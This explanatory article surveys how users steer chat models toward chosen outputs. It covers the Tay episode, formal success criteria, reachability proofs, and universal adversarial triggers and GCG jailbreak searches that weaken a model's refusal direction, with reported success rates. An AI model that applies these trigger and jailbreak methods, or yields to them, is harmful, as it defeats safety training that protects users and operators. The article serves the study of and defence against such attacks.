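# Steering Deployed Chat Models Toward Chosen Outputs Through Conversation

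## How chat models work and what a user can influence

A chat model is a program that produces the next reply in a conversation. A user who can only send it messages can still influence its replies, and can sometimes get it to produce an output chosen in advance, called the *target*. The target can be an exact word or a general kind of statement. *Steering* means choosing messages to reach a target that the model would otherwise be unlikely to produce. A much-cited early example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within a day.

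### Tay

Microsoft built Tay to imitate the speech of a 19-year-old American, and promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. The company took Tay offline after about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets, because many of the tweets were racist, antisemitic or misogynist. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had filtered and stress-tested Tay, and that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not identify.

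Outsiders thought users had exploited a command: if a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next. According to a timeline that Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, published on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), users of the message board 4chan started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day. They spent hours baiting it, with some funny results and little damage. At about 16:50 someone found the command by accident, and five minutes later instructions were on 4chan. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a blogger who had gone through tens of thousands of the tweets concluded that users had almost always dictated the objectionable ones.

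The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) agreed that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copies but pointed to others that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas also examined that reply and took it for an ordinary machine-generated sentence that linked related words from a large body of text but misplaced them. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* has a worse example, in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that it was made up.

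Much of the press said instead that Tay had learned from its abusers. PromptRiskDB, which carries a record of the case from the security organisation MITRE, classes it as corruption of Tay's training data and holds that the dictated text skewed what Tay wrote later. Thomas at first wrote much the same in Exploring Possibility Space, but withdrew the claim after finding no sign that Tay ever reused the dictated text. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues that software which changes through its interactions always carries this sort of risk, but its argument is about what developers owe the public and doesn't trace any particular tweet to learning. The example most suggestive of learning comes from Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. A user tweeted that a conspiracy theory about the 9/11 attacks seemed likely, and Tay soon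 tweeted it as fact. Even then, Tay might have been echoing the message without learning anything lasting.

Little of the episode clearly counts as steering. Users got exactly the tweets they dictated, but if Thomas is right that a hand-written rule repeated their text unchanged, the part of Tay that composed sentences had no role. Anything Tay did learn from its users would be *poisoning*, the term NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses for attacks on a model's training. That leaves a small number of replies that Tay composed itself in answer to a user's question. Those count as steering if the user was trying to elicit them, and there is no evidence of that in the Gervais case.

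Tay nevertheless became a motivating example for researchers. *Chat as Expected* (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to automate steering, cites Tay at the start and describes troublemakers trying a variety of inputs until the bot produced something inappropriate. That description is somewhat misleading for the worst tweets, because users mostly typed in the text they wanted Tay to post.

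### From message to reply

Current chat models write a reply one *token* at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. Because of the random draw, the same message can get different replies.

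"All the text so far" has four parts. First comes the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the company running the service writes and that users normally can't see or edit. Then comes the *conversation history*, meaning the earlier turns, where a *turn* is one user message together with the model's reply. After that come the new message and whatever part of the reply already exists. If $s$ is the system prompt, $H$ the history, $q$ the new message and $w_1, \dots, w_N$ the words of the reply, the probability of getting exactly that reply is

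$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N \mid s,H,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid s,H,q,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

Steering comes down to raising this number for some reply, or for any of a large set of replies that would all do.

An attacker doesn't get to choose everything to the right of the bar. The model's *weights*, the numbers that training has set and that determine all these probabilities, normally stay fixed while people chat with it. (This is a real difference from Tay as Microsoft advertised it.) The system prompt belongs to the operator. That leaves the new message and the history, and the history keeps growing. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing attacks that run over several turns, write the reply at turn $t$ as

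$$r_t=\mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $H_{t-1}$ holds every earlier pair of message and reply. By the eleventh turn the model is working from twenty earlier texts. The user wrote ten of them, and the other ten are replies to what the user wrote. The user can't type the model's half of the history in an ordinary chat window but has a good deal of influence over it.

As a harmless example with invented figures, suppose the target is the word "pelican". A user who opens by asking for a name for a rowing boat might get "Pelican" one time in a thousand. If the user first spends three turns discussing coastal birds, and the model writes a paragraph about how well pelicans float, the same request might give "Pelican" one time in five. The model is the same in both cases, and the odds differ only because the input text differs.

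Liu and colleagues use a shorter formula, in which the dialogue model produces a response $D(S)$ to a single input sentence $S$, with no history. The attacker therefore only has to find one sentence that produces the output they want. When a system has a history, the attacker can also use earlier messages to influence later responses, and has to decide what to send first and how to react to the model's replies.

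Many products also give the model text from web pages or company documents. Attackers can plant instructions in that text, and NIST lists this as indirect prompt injection, separate from direct attacks. Steering through conversation falls in the direct category, where the attacker is the user.

### Safety training, refusals and filters

A model that has only learned to continue text will continue nearly anything, including a conversation in which someone asks for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further, using examples of good replies and ratings of its own replies, so that it answers helpfully and declines certain requests. This *safety training* changes the model's weights.

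A *refusal* is a reply that declines a request. The model generates it the same way as any other reply, because training has made those words likely in certain contexts. A different context can make them less likely, so the conversation history matters for safety as well as for harmless topics such as pelicans.

*Filters* are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Either can block the text or replace it with a stock answer. A filter can be a list of banned words or a *classifier*, a model trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the defender can use both input and output filters and rewrite the system prompt, without changing the model's weights.

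Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had apparently put no automated filter on specific terms in Tay, but Thomas found a rule that overrode Tay's usual replies on one topic, the "Gamergate" controversy. MIT Technology Review reported an expert's advice that Tay should have refused to respond to words like "genocide" or answered them with a canned remark. A list of such words is easy to build, but it also blocks students' history questions that contain them and misses insults that avoid them.

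### What the attacker can see

How efficiently someone can steer a model depends on how much the model's interface reveals.

*Query access*, which every ordinary user has, is the ability to send messages and read replies without seeing inside the system. Zhang and colleagues assume a strict version, in which the attacker sees only the text of the replies and has no access to the weights, the system prompt, the safety classifiers or the scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

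*Score access* is query access plus the probabilities the model assigns to words. These probabilities help an attacker compare failed attempts. In the pelican example, suppose three messages all fail to produce the word. The failures may look much alike with query access alone, but if the attacker can see that the word's probability was 0.0001 after the first message, 0.002 after the second and 0.03 after the third, they know which message to build on.

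*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a study of how to recover hidden prompts, describes an OpenAI interface that returned the probability of the likeliest word and let callers raise or lower the odds of words they chose. With both features, a caller can work out the probability of any word. The caller searches for the smallest increase that makes the chosen word overtake the likeliest one, and the size of that increase shows how far behind the word was. Each query can halve the range left to search, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold.

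*White-box access* means access to the model itself. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), this includes the weights, the *activations* (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer), the *gradients*, and the ability to train the model further. A gradient measures how a small change in one quantity, such as the numbers that represent the input, would change another, such as the probability of the target. An attacker who has gradients can calculate which changes to the input are promising instead of guessing. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights has white-box access to their own copy, but a user of the same model on someone else's server may have only query access.

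Query access is usually called "black-box" access, but sources define the term differently. NIST counts a model's confidence scores as part of query access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* puts sampling probabilities in an intermediate "grey-box" category, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does the same with log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues use "black-box" in their title, but in one of their two tasks, where the target is a single word, the attacker's training signal comes from the dialogue model's own word probabilities, which requires access to scores. Only the other task, where the target is the meaning of a whole sentence, relies on replies alone, as a person typing into a chat window must.

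Query access also limits what a failed attack can prove. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that sampling alone can't efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, so results are sensitive to the techniques an evaluator uses. If a hundred messages fail to reach a target, that is stronger evidence that those messages don't work than that the model can't be steered there.

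### Reinforcement learning and perplexity

In *reinforcement learning*, a program takes *actions* in an environment and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well things went. It then adjusts its *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, to increase its average reward. For a program that writes text, the situation is the words written so far and the action is the next word. Liu and colleagues train such a program against a dialogue model. The program writes a sentence, the dialogue model responds, and a scoring rule turns the result into a reward. Training then makes the word choices that led to high rewards more probable. The method doesn't require the dialogue model's gradients, so attackers who have only query access can still use it. Training starts slowly because an untrained program writes nearly random sentences, and hardly any of them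 receive a reward. Developers also use reinforcement learning in safety training, with ratings of the model's replies as the reward.

*Perplexity* measures how unnatural a text looks to a language model. The model goes through the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{perplexity}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)^{-1/N}.$$

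If the four words of "the cat sat down" have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words at every step. If the last word is instead "perpendicular", with a probability of 1/1024, the perplexity rises to 16. Perplexity matters for steering because an automated search for effective inputs can produce strings that no person would write, and a filter can look for their high perplexity. However, perplexity depends on the model used to calculate it, and a part number or a line of dialect can have a perplexity as high as that of a hostile string.

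## What counts as making a model say a chosen thing

To decide whether a user has steered a model, one has to know which replies the user was after and how likely those replies were anyway. Let $Y^*$ be the set of replies that would satisfy the user, fixed before they send anything. It may contain one sentence or billions. Write $c$ for the messages the user chooses, and $o$ for ordinary messages, the kind people send when they don't have this target in mind. The user steers the model if

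$$P(r\in Y^*\mid c)\ \ge\ \theta\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(r\in Y^*\mid o)\ \le\ \beta,$$

where $r$ is the model's reply and $\theta$ is much larger than $\beta$. In the rowing-boat example, talking about coastal birds first raised the chance of "Pelican" from one in a thousand to one in five. With $\beta=0.01$ and $\theta=0.1$ that is steering. With $\theta=0.5$ it isn't.

Random sampling gives every reply some tiny probability whatever the user writes, so every target would count if the chosen messages only had to make it possible. *BOReFT* (2026), which steers models by adjusting their internal numbers instead of their prompts, faces the same problem and also solves it with a threshold, counting an output as reachable only if a single sample produces it with at least a chosen probability.

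In a conversation the user gets several chances. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that run over several turns, give the score to a *judge*, the person, classifier or model that decides whether a reply meets the target. If $s_t$ is the judge's score at turn $t$, the attack succeeds when

$$s_t\ge\tau\quad\text{for some }t\le N,$$

where $\tau$ is the passing score and $N$ the number of turns allowed. That number is part of the attacker's *budget*, which also covers retries and total queries. A claim of success means little without the judge and the budget.

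### Four kinds of target

The strictest target is an exact string, where even a misplaced comma counts as a failure. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call this string elicitation and rate each prompt by the probability that the model responds with the whole string.

A required word is easier, because it only has to appear somewhere in the reply. Liu and colleagues use this criterion for the word task in *Chat as Expected*.

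Requiring only a similar meaning is looser still. In *Say What I Want*, an earlier paper from the same group, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) look for inputs that produce a target sentence or something close to it. They measure closeness with *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They add up the embeddings of the words in each sentence, scale the result, and take the cosine of the angle between the two sums. A cosine of 1 means the sums point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

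The loosest target is a kind of behaviour, such as giving medical advice or praising a rival's product. It needs a description in words and a judge to apply that description. In the investigator study, the description is a question paired with the wanted answer. For example, the question is why veins look blue, and the wanted answer is that the blood in them is deoxygenated. A second model reads the reply and gives the probability that the wanted answer fits the reply.

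Suppose a user wants "Pelicans float well" and the model replies "Pelicans float badly". Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two will do here. Let "pelicans" be $(3,0)$, "float" $(1,2)$, "well" $(0,2)$ and "badly" $(1,1)$. The target adds up to $(4,4)$ and the reply to $(5,3)$, so

$$\cos=\frac{4\cdot5+4\cdot3}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{5^2+3^2}}=\frac{32}{\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{34}}\approx0.97.$$

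| Kind of target | Target in the example | Success condition | "Pelicans float badly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | "Pelicans float well" | $r=y^*$ | Failure |
| Required word | "pelicans" | $w^*\in r$ | Success |
| Similar meaning | Close to "Pelicans float well" | $\mathrm{sim}(r,y^*)\ge0.9$ | Success |
| Kind of behaviour | Praises pelicans as floaters | $J(r,b)\ge\tau$ | Failure |

($J(r,b)$ is the judge's score for how well reply $r$ shows behaviour $b$.)

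The reply means the opposite of the target but still passes the test for similar meaning. The numbers here are invented, but tests that add up word embeddings do have this weakness. "Well" and "badly" occur in the same sorts of sentences, so their embeddings tend to be close. Adding embeddings also discards word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the maximum similarity score of 1.

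The criteria are ordered from strictest to loosest by roughly how many replies each accepts, but a reply can still pass a stricter test and fail a looser one. For example, "Those big-billed birds are wonderfully buoyant" clearly praises pelicans but lacks the required word. An *attack success rate*, the share of targets an attacker reaches, therefore can't be compared across different kinds of target, and even changing the judge can change the rate.

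### Injection, poisoning, persuasion and accidents

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instructions. That attacker may get exactly the output they wanted, but the user is a victim. Unlike a user who steers the model, the attacker often can't see the reply and adjust.

Poisoning can affect everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas steering changes only the text in one user's conversation. Li and colleagues make the same distinction in the threat model of *SoK*, which excludes attacks that modify the model, its safety training data or the infrastructure it runs on.

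Ordinary persuasion is harder to separate from steering. A user who points out a slip in a model's arithmetic and gets a corrected answer has made that answer more likely by choosing the right words. If the user already had the correct answer in mind, this counts as steering under the formula above. The difference lies in the user's attitude to the target. Someone arguing in good faith gives reasons that bear on whether the answer is true and would drop the answer if those reasons turned out to be bad, while someone steering wants the output either way. A transcript may not show which the user was doing, and an attacker can also use good arguments.

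Finally, a model that insults a user who asked an innocent question has not been steered, because nobody chose the insult in advance. This is true even if the reply matches word for word what an attacker would have wanted. The rate of such accidents does affect how much an attack proves. If one ordinary message in ten already produces an insult, $\beta$ is 0.1, and an attacker who gets one insult in a handful of tries has shown very little.

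### Hard cases

Asking a model to repeat a sentence meets the definition, because the request makes an unlikely sentence likely. In the investigator study, Li and colleagues accept this as a valid but uninteresting solution. Some of their prompt-writing models learned to do little else, and the team changed the training to penalise strategies already found in earlier rounds. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, add that the user has to know the text already, so repetition can't extract information the user lacks. Repetition is more interesting when the model is supposed to refuse to write the sentence, because the user has to overcome the refusal and can then show other people a screenshot of what the model wrote.

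**A target does not count if the model would have produced it anyway.** If ordinary messages often get the same reply, the second half of the definition fails. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of models trained to have odd habits, uses six yes-or-no questions for scoring, one of which is whether a normally trained assistant would have given the same answer. For steering, the matching question is whether the same model would have given the same answer to an ordinary message.

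*Say What I Want* addresses the issue by using two sets of targets. Liu and colleagues fed 10,000 tweets into the dialogue model and drew the first set from its responses. They took the second from text people had written on Twitter. Each target in the first set has at least one ordinary input known to produce it. The second set has no such guarantee, so successes there are stronger evidence of steering.

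Whoever sets the target has to specify whether quoting it counts as saying it. Suppose the target is "Pelicans float badly" and the model replies, "Some sailors claim that pelicans float badly, but they are wrong." The reply contains the target but rejects the claim. If the target is a slogan that a company never wants to see under its logo, its appearance may be enough, because a user can crop the screenshot. But if the target is a false medical claim, a reply that quotes the claim in order to correct it is a good reply. A test that only checks for words or strings can't separate quotation from assertion.

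A sentence that is harmless on its own can do damage in context. In 2023 a car dealer's chatbot replied to a user that it would sell them a vehicle for one dollar. The same words would bother nobody in a short story, but here they were embarrassing because the chatbot appeared to speak for a business that sells cars. This counts as steering if the user set out to get the agreement, since an ordinary customer asking about prices would be very unlikely to get that offer. The target is best described as a kind of behaviour, roughly "accepts an absurd price in the dealer's name", and a judge needs to know where the sentence appeared to score it.

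A chatbot's wrong answer can hurt the company that deployed it even if nobody steered the model. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) cites a 2024 ruling in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer-service chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement fare policy. A mistake like this can cost a company as much as a successful attack, and probably more, since a customer who believes a wrong answer has a better claim than one who extracted it as a joke.

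### Which outputs a prompt can reach

So far the target has been something the model could produce. Whether a given output is available at all is a separate question, and Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, approached it with control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs move a system such as an aircraft into a desired state. Take a fixed piece of text $x_0$. Its *reachable set* $\mathcal{R}^k(x_0)$ contains every output that the model produces after $x_0$ when someone puts a suitable prompt of at most $k$ tokens in front. The software always picks the likeliest next token, so there is no randomness. For a collection of texts and targets $(x_0,y)$, a model is *k-ε controllable* if

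$$\Pr\{y\notin\mathcal{R}^k(x_0)\}\le\epsilon,$$

in other words if at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets is out of reach.

The experiments used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, with opening texts from Wikipedia articles and a single token as the target. For each text and target, a program searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the model produce the target, using the model's gradients for longer prompts. In 5,000 cases where the target was the token that came next in the article, the search succeeded over 97% of the time. This was a relatively easy test because the model would often have chosen that token anyway. A harder test used 25 texts and, for each, the 75 tokens with the highest probability. The search found prompts that produced at least 85% of these targets in every model.

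The hardest test used targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from the most likely token to the least likely, and the search found working prompts for only 46% of them with Falcon-7b. Among the targets with working prompts, unlikely tokens didn't need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A low initial probability is therefore weak evidence that a prompt can't produce an output.

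These figures are lower bounds, since a better search might find prompts for some of the other 54%. Showing that an output is unreachable requires a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues have one for a single *attention layer*, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. If the fixed text pulls the layer's output away from the target by more than $k\gamma$, where $\gamma$ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the size of the inputs, no prompt of $k$ tokens can make the layer produce the target. This limit grows in proportion to $k$, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs out of reach. However, the theorem covers the numbers inside one layer and doesn't identify words that a whole model can't produce.

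Two later papers appear to contradict each other. In one, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that GPT-type models can produce any output from some input, for all but a vanishingly small set of weight settings. A layer adds a correction to its input $x$, giving $x+f(\mathrm{norm}(x))$. The correction is limited in size because the layer first rescales the input to a limited size. To get the output $y$, one needs an $x$ that equals $y-f(\mathrm{norm}(x))$, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. As a demonstration, they made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 New York Times article, which the 2019 model can't have seen in training. They warn that reproducing a text under unusual inputs is poor evidence that a model has memorised it.

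Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove that most long outputs have no prompt at all. (A *transformer* is the design behind nearly all current chat models.) Their argument is a count. Computers round numbers, so each position in a prompt can hold only some finite number $K$ of distinguishable values. A prompt with $m$ positions then has at most $K^m$ distinguishable versions, and each leads to one output. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^n$ possible outputs of length $n$. Once

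$$n>\frac{\ln K}{\ln V}\,m,$$

there are more outputs than prompts. With toy values of $K=1{,}000{,}000$, $V=100$ and $m=1$, every output of three tokens might be reachable, but at most 1% of those with four tokens and 0.01% of those with five.

Experiments on models with up to 3 billion weights are consistent with this. To make a model generate a given passage, the researchers tuned one to five prompt positions as freely adjustable numbers rather than words. Success stayed high up to a certain passage length and then dropped sharply, and that length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of positions. By their most refined estimates, the theoretical limit was about five to eleven times higher than what the models achieved. Models that the researchers trained to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens did so almost perfectly, but they too failed abruptly once the strings were long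 enough.

The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Jiang and Haghtalab allow inputs of unlimited precision and look at what the model computes in a single pass, while Meyer and colleagues count what a model that rounds its numbers can generate token by token. Someone typing into a chat window has less freedom than either paper allows, because each token has a fixed set of numbers. The limits that Meyer and colleagues found therefore also apply to typed prompts, but Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their guarantee does not. Random sampling does little to get around these limits. A reply with a probability above one half must consist of the most likely token at every step. If no prompt produces a reply when the software always picks the most likely token, no prompt can give that reply a probability above one half.

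This still does little to reassure a company worried about its chatbot, because most of the unreachable strings are gibberish that nobody wants. If the target is a kind of behaviour, an enormous number of replies would count, and the attacker needs to reach only one of them.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, studied reachability in actual dialogue. They asked three small chat models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told the model its score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. A score counted as controllable if the conversation could reach it from at least 90% of opening messages. After five turns, none of the models covered the whole scale. When the first request included five examples, two of the three did. The models also overshot the requested score, even though the feedback included both that score and the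 one they had just received.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe part of the scale in this experiment as certified unreachable for one of the models, Gemma3-4B, which is too strong if it means that no user could reach it. Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input produces each end of the scale. Their guarantee covers only outcomes that occur with a certain minimum frequency under their own message templates, and they say it doesn't apply to other inputs.

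### Reachable but hard to find

A model might write "pelican" only when the message contains one particular ten-digit number, and otherwise write "no". A very short prompt can produce the word. But there are ten billion such numbers and each wrong guess gets the same "no", so someone without a hint would need about five billion attempts on average.

Real models are rarely that unhelpful, but they have far more possible prompts. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about $10^{48}$ possible ten-token prompts. Bhargava and colleagues could find good prompts because they had gradients, which a user with only query access doesn't have.

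Cheng and colleagues work out how many conversations a purely random search needs. Divide the possible outcomes into $Q$ groups, and suppose one wants to see every group that comes up with probability at least $p$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of missing any. It is enough to sample

$$m\ \ge\ \max\!\left(Q,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/Q)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

conversations. For ten groups and a 5% chance of a miss, outcomes with a probability of one in a hundred take 528 conversations. Outcomes with a probability of one in a million take about 5.3 million, which is more than most services would let one user send.

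Attackers don't search at random. Jiang and Haghtalab note that finding the right input may be intractable in the worst case, but an attacker needs to succeed only in some cases. Many *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent, are already known, which they take as a sign that computational difficulty is rarely the obstacle.

How much an attacker learns from a failed attempt depends on the kind of target. If the target is an exact string or a required word, a reply either matches or doesn't. If the target is a similar meaning, the attacker can calculate from the reply alone how close it came, and so can recognize near misses and build on them. Both papers by Liu and colleagues use that similarity score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

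## Universal triggers: one text for many inputs

Searching separately for each input takes many queries, most of which fail. A *universal trigger* is one fixed piece of text that pushes a model toward a target output when added to many different inputs. An attacker can find a trigger once, then reuse it or share it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found triggers for several kinds of language model. Adding three unrelated words to the start of film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%. A six-token trigger made GPT-2, which continues whatever text it receives, write racist passages.

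### How the search works

Suppose the target is text about pelicans, and a trigger $a$ should produce it whatever the user's own text $u$ happens to be. Wallace and colleagues thought it impossible to force one exact sentence after every input, because a good model continues the user's text grammatically. They aimed instead for anything similar to a set $Y$ of sample outputs. In terms of logarithms, the goal is to make this sum as large as possible:

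$$F(a)=\sum_{u}\sum_{y\in Y}\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid a,u,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The score sums log probabilities over the inputs, the sample outputs and the words of each output. For example, let $Y$ contain only the word "pelican" and try two triggers on three inputs. The word's probability is 0.9, 0.001 and 0.001 with trigger A, and 0.2 on every input with trigger B. B has the higher score (−4.8 against −13.9), although A has the higher average probability (0.30 against 0.20).

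Wallace and colleagues print a slightly different formula for text generation, which minimises the sum of $\log(1-p)$. By that measure A scores better, with −2.3 against −0.7. The difference affects how to read a success rate, because "30%" can describe a trigger that nearly always works on three inputs in ten or one that works 30% of the time on every input.

The search starts from a filler word repeated a few times and improves it one token at a time. Every token has an embedding, and the gradient estimates how the *loss*, a number that falls as the trigger gets better, would respond to a change in that embedding. Replacing a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$ changes the loss by about

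$$(e'-e)\cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient. With $e=(1,1)$ and $g=(2,-1)$, a swap to $(0,2)$ should change the loss by −3 and a swap to $(2,1)$ by +2, so only the swap to $(0,2)$ is worth trying. The program then runs the model on the most promising swaps to see what they really do, keeps the best and goes on to the next position.

GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a six-token trigger has about 300,000 possible single swaps. One gradient calculation ranks them all, whereas trial and error would require running the model 300,000 times. Once the trigger is found, anyone with query access can use it by pasting it into a message.

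An attacker can therefore search for a trigger on a model they have downloaded and send it to one they can only query, hoping it *transfers*, meaning that it also works there. Wallace and colleagues found a trigger that transferred between two sizes of GPT-2. It produced explicitly racist text in 63% of samples from the small version they had searched on, and in 58% from a version three times the size.

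Gradients may matter less than the arithmetic suggests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared gradient-guided and random swaps in the same kind of search. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, random swaps did at least as well, succeeding about 33% of the time compared with 25% for gradient-guided swaps. The random search still used the target output's probability to choose between swaps, so this kind of search needs at least access to the model's scores.

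### A trigger inside a conversation

The strings this search produces are mostly gibberish and would stand out in a chat. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) tried to make triggers that fit the conversation. They compared three attacks meant to draw a toxic reply from DialoGPT, a dialogue model from 2020.

One was the original method with a six-token trigger. Another added a term for fluency, so that the search maximised

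$$\sum_{y\in Y}\left[\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid a,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})+\sum_{j}\log p(a_j\mid a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})\right].$$

The sum over $i$ rewards triggers that lead to toxic output, and the sum over $j$ rewards triggers whose words plausibly follow one another. The second sum makes the trigger more grammatical but not more relevant to the conversation, because the formula doesn't include the conversation history.

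The remaining attack searched only for single trigger words, to keep its messages relevant to the conversation. A dialogue model received the history and a trigger word and wrote a natural message around that word. The attacker collected ten candidate messages and chose one by its toxicity score, ranging from the most toxic in the strongest variant to the least toxic in the mildest. Only the trigger word is reusable, because the model has to write a new message for each conversation.

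Mehrabi and colleagues generated 100 conversations of ten turns, with DialoGPT on both sides. Half began with a sentence from a dataset about neutral Wikipedia topics and half with one from Reddit. The attack always came at the third turn. They then used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of the attack text:

| Text | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original trigger | about 10,000,000 |
| Trigger with fluency term | about 10,000 |
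| Message written around one trigger word (strongest variant) | about 160 |
| DialoGPT conversation with no attack | about 39 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all of GPT-2's tokens would score about 50,000, so GPT-2 predicted the original triggers much less accurately than random guessing would have.

The more natural attacks were about as effective as the original gibberish. Two of three toxicity classifiers ranked the fluency version and the strongest one-word variant highest, and the third ranked the original first. Three human raters per conversation judged about 20% of the replies toxic, with similar rates for all three attacks. They also rated the one-word messages most fluent and most relevant.

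It is hard to say how much of that 20% is due to steering. The raters saw no conversations without an attack, so there is no human estimate of how often DialoGPT was toxic anyway. The strongest variant's messages were also rude, and DialoGPT may mostly have been responding to rudeness with rudeness. On a scale from 0 to 1, those messages had an average toxicity of 0.61 and the replies to them 0.21, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for the mildest variant.

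There is some evidence that the trigger words mattered. When Mehrabi and colleagues masked them as a comparison for their proposed defence, toxic replies to the strongest variant fell by 75%. But the masked word may well have been the rude one. The study didn't run the better test of sending the most toxic of ten messages written without any trigger word. It also didn't test transfer to another chat model. Its "transferability" results show whether other toxicity classifiers agree that the replies are toxic.

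### Inputs, targets and positions

"Universal" can mean that a trigger works on many inputs, for many targets, on many models or at many points in a conversation. Evidence that a trigger is universal in one of these senses is weak evidence that it is universal in the others.

There is good evidence that one trigger can work on many inputs. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the 2019 search to safety-trained chat models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), places the trigger after a request the model would normally refuse and searches for text that makes the reply more likely to open by agreeing. They optimised one trigger on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and on 84% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's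 Llama 2.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, confirm part of this, despite their title. They too optimised triggers on 25 requests, and the triggers that succeeded on these also worked on new requests, including some from quite different domains such as hate speech. The results were clearest for models whose safety training consisted only of imitating example answers.

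Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. They generated 10,000 triggers for each of four open models and looked at the models' activations. Earlier research had identified a *refusal direction* $v$, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. If $h$ is the activation for a request alone and $h'$ the activation once the trigger follows it, the trigger's push away from refusal is

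$$h\cdot v-h'\cdot v.$$

Triggers with a large push were more likely to work on new requests, and requests that started with a low $h\cdot v$ were easier to get answered. If one request starts at 5 and another at 2, a push of 4 lowers them to 1 and −2. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some triggers failed on the request Ball and colleagues had optimised them for but worked on others. These results make sense if one mechanism handles refusals on many topics and the trigger weakens it.

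The same explanation suggests why universality across targets is more limited. Even with a trigger that weakens refusal, the request still has to specify what the model should say. Such a trigger wouldn't help get a model to name a rowing boat "Pelican", since the model wouldn't refuse to use that name anyway. To elicit exact strings, Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each one, and succeeded with 88% of strings on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2.

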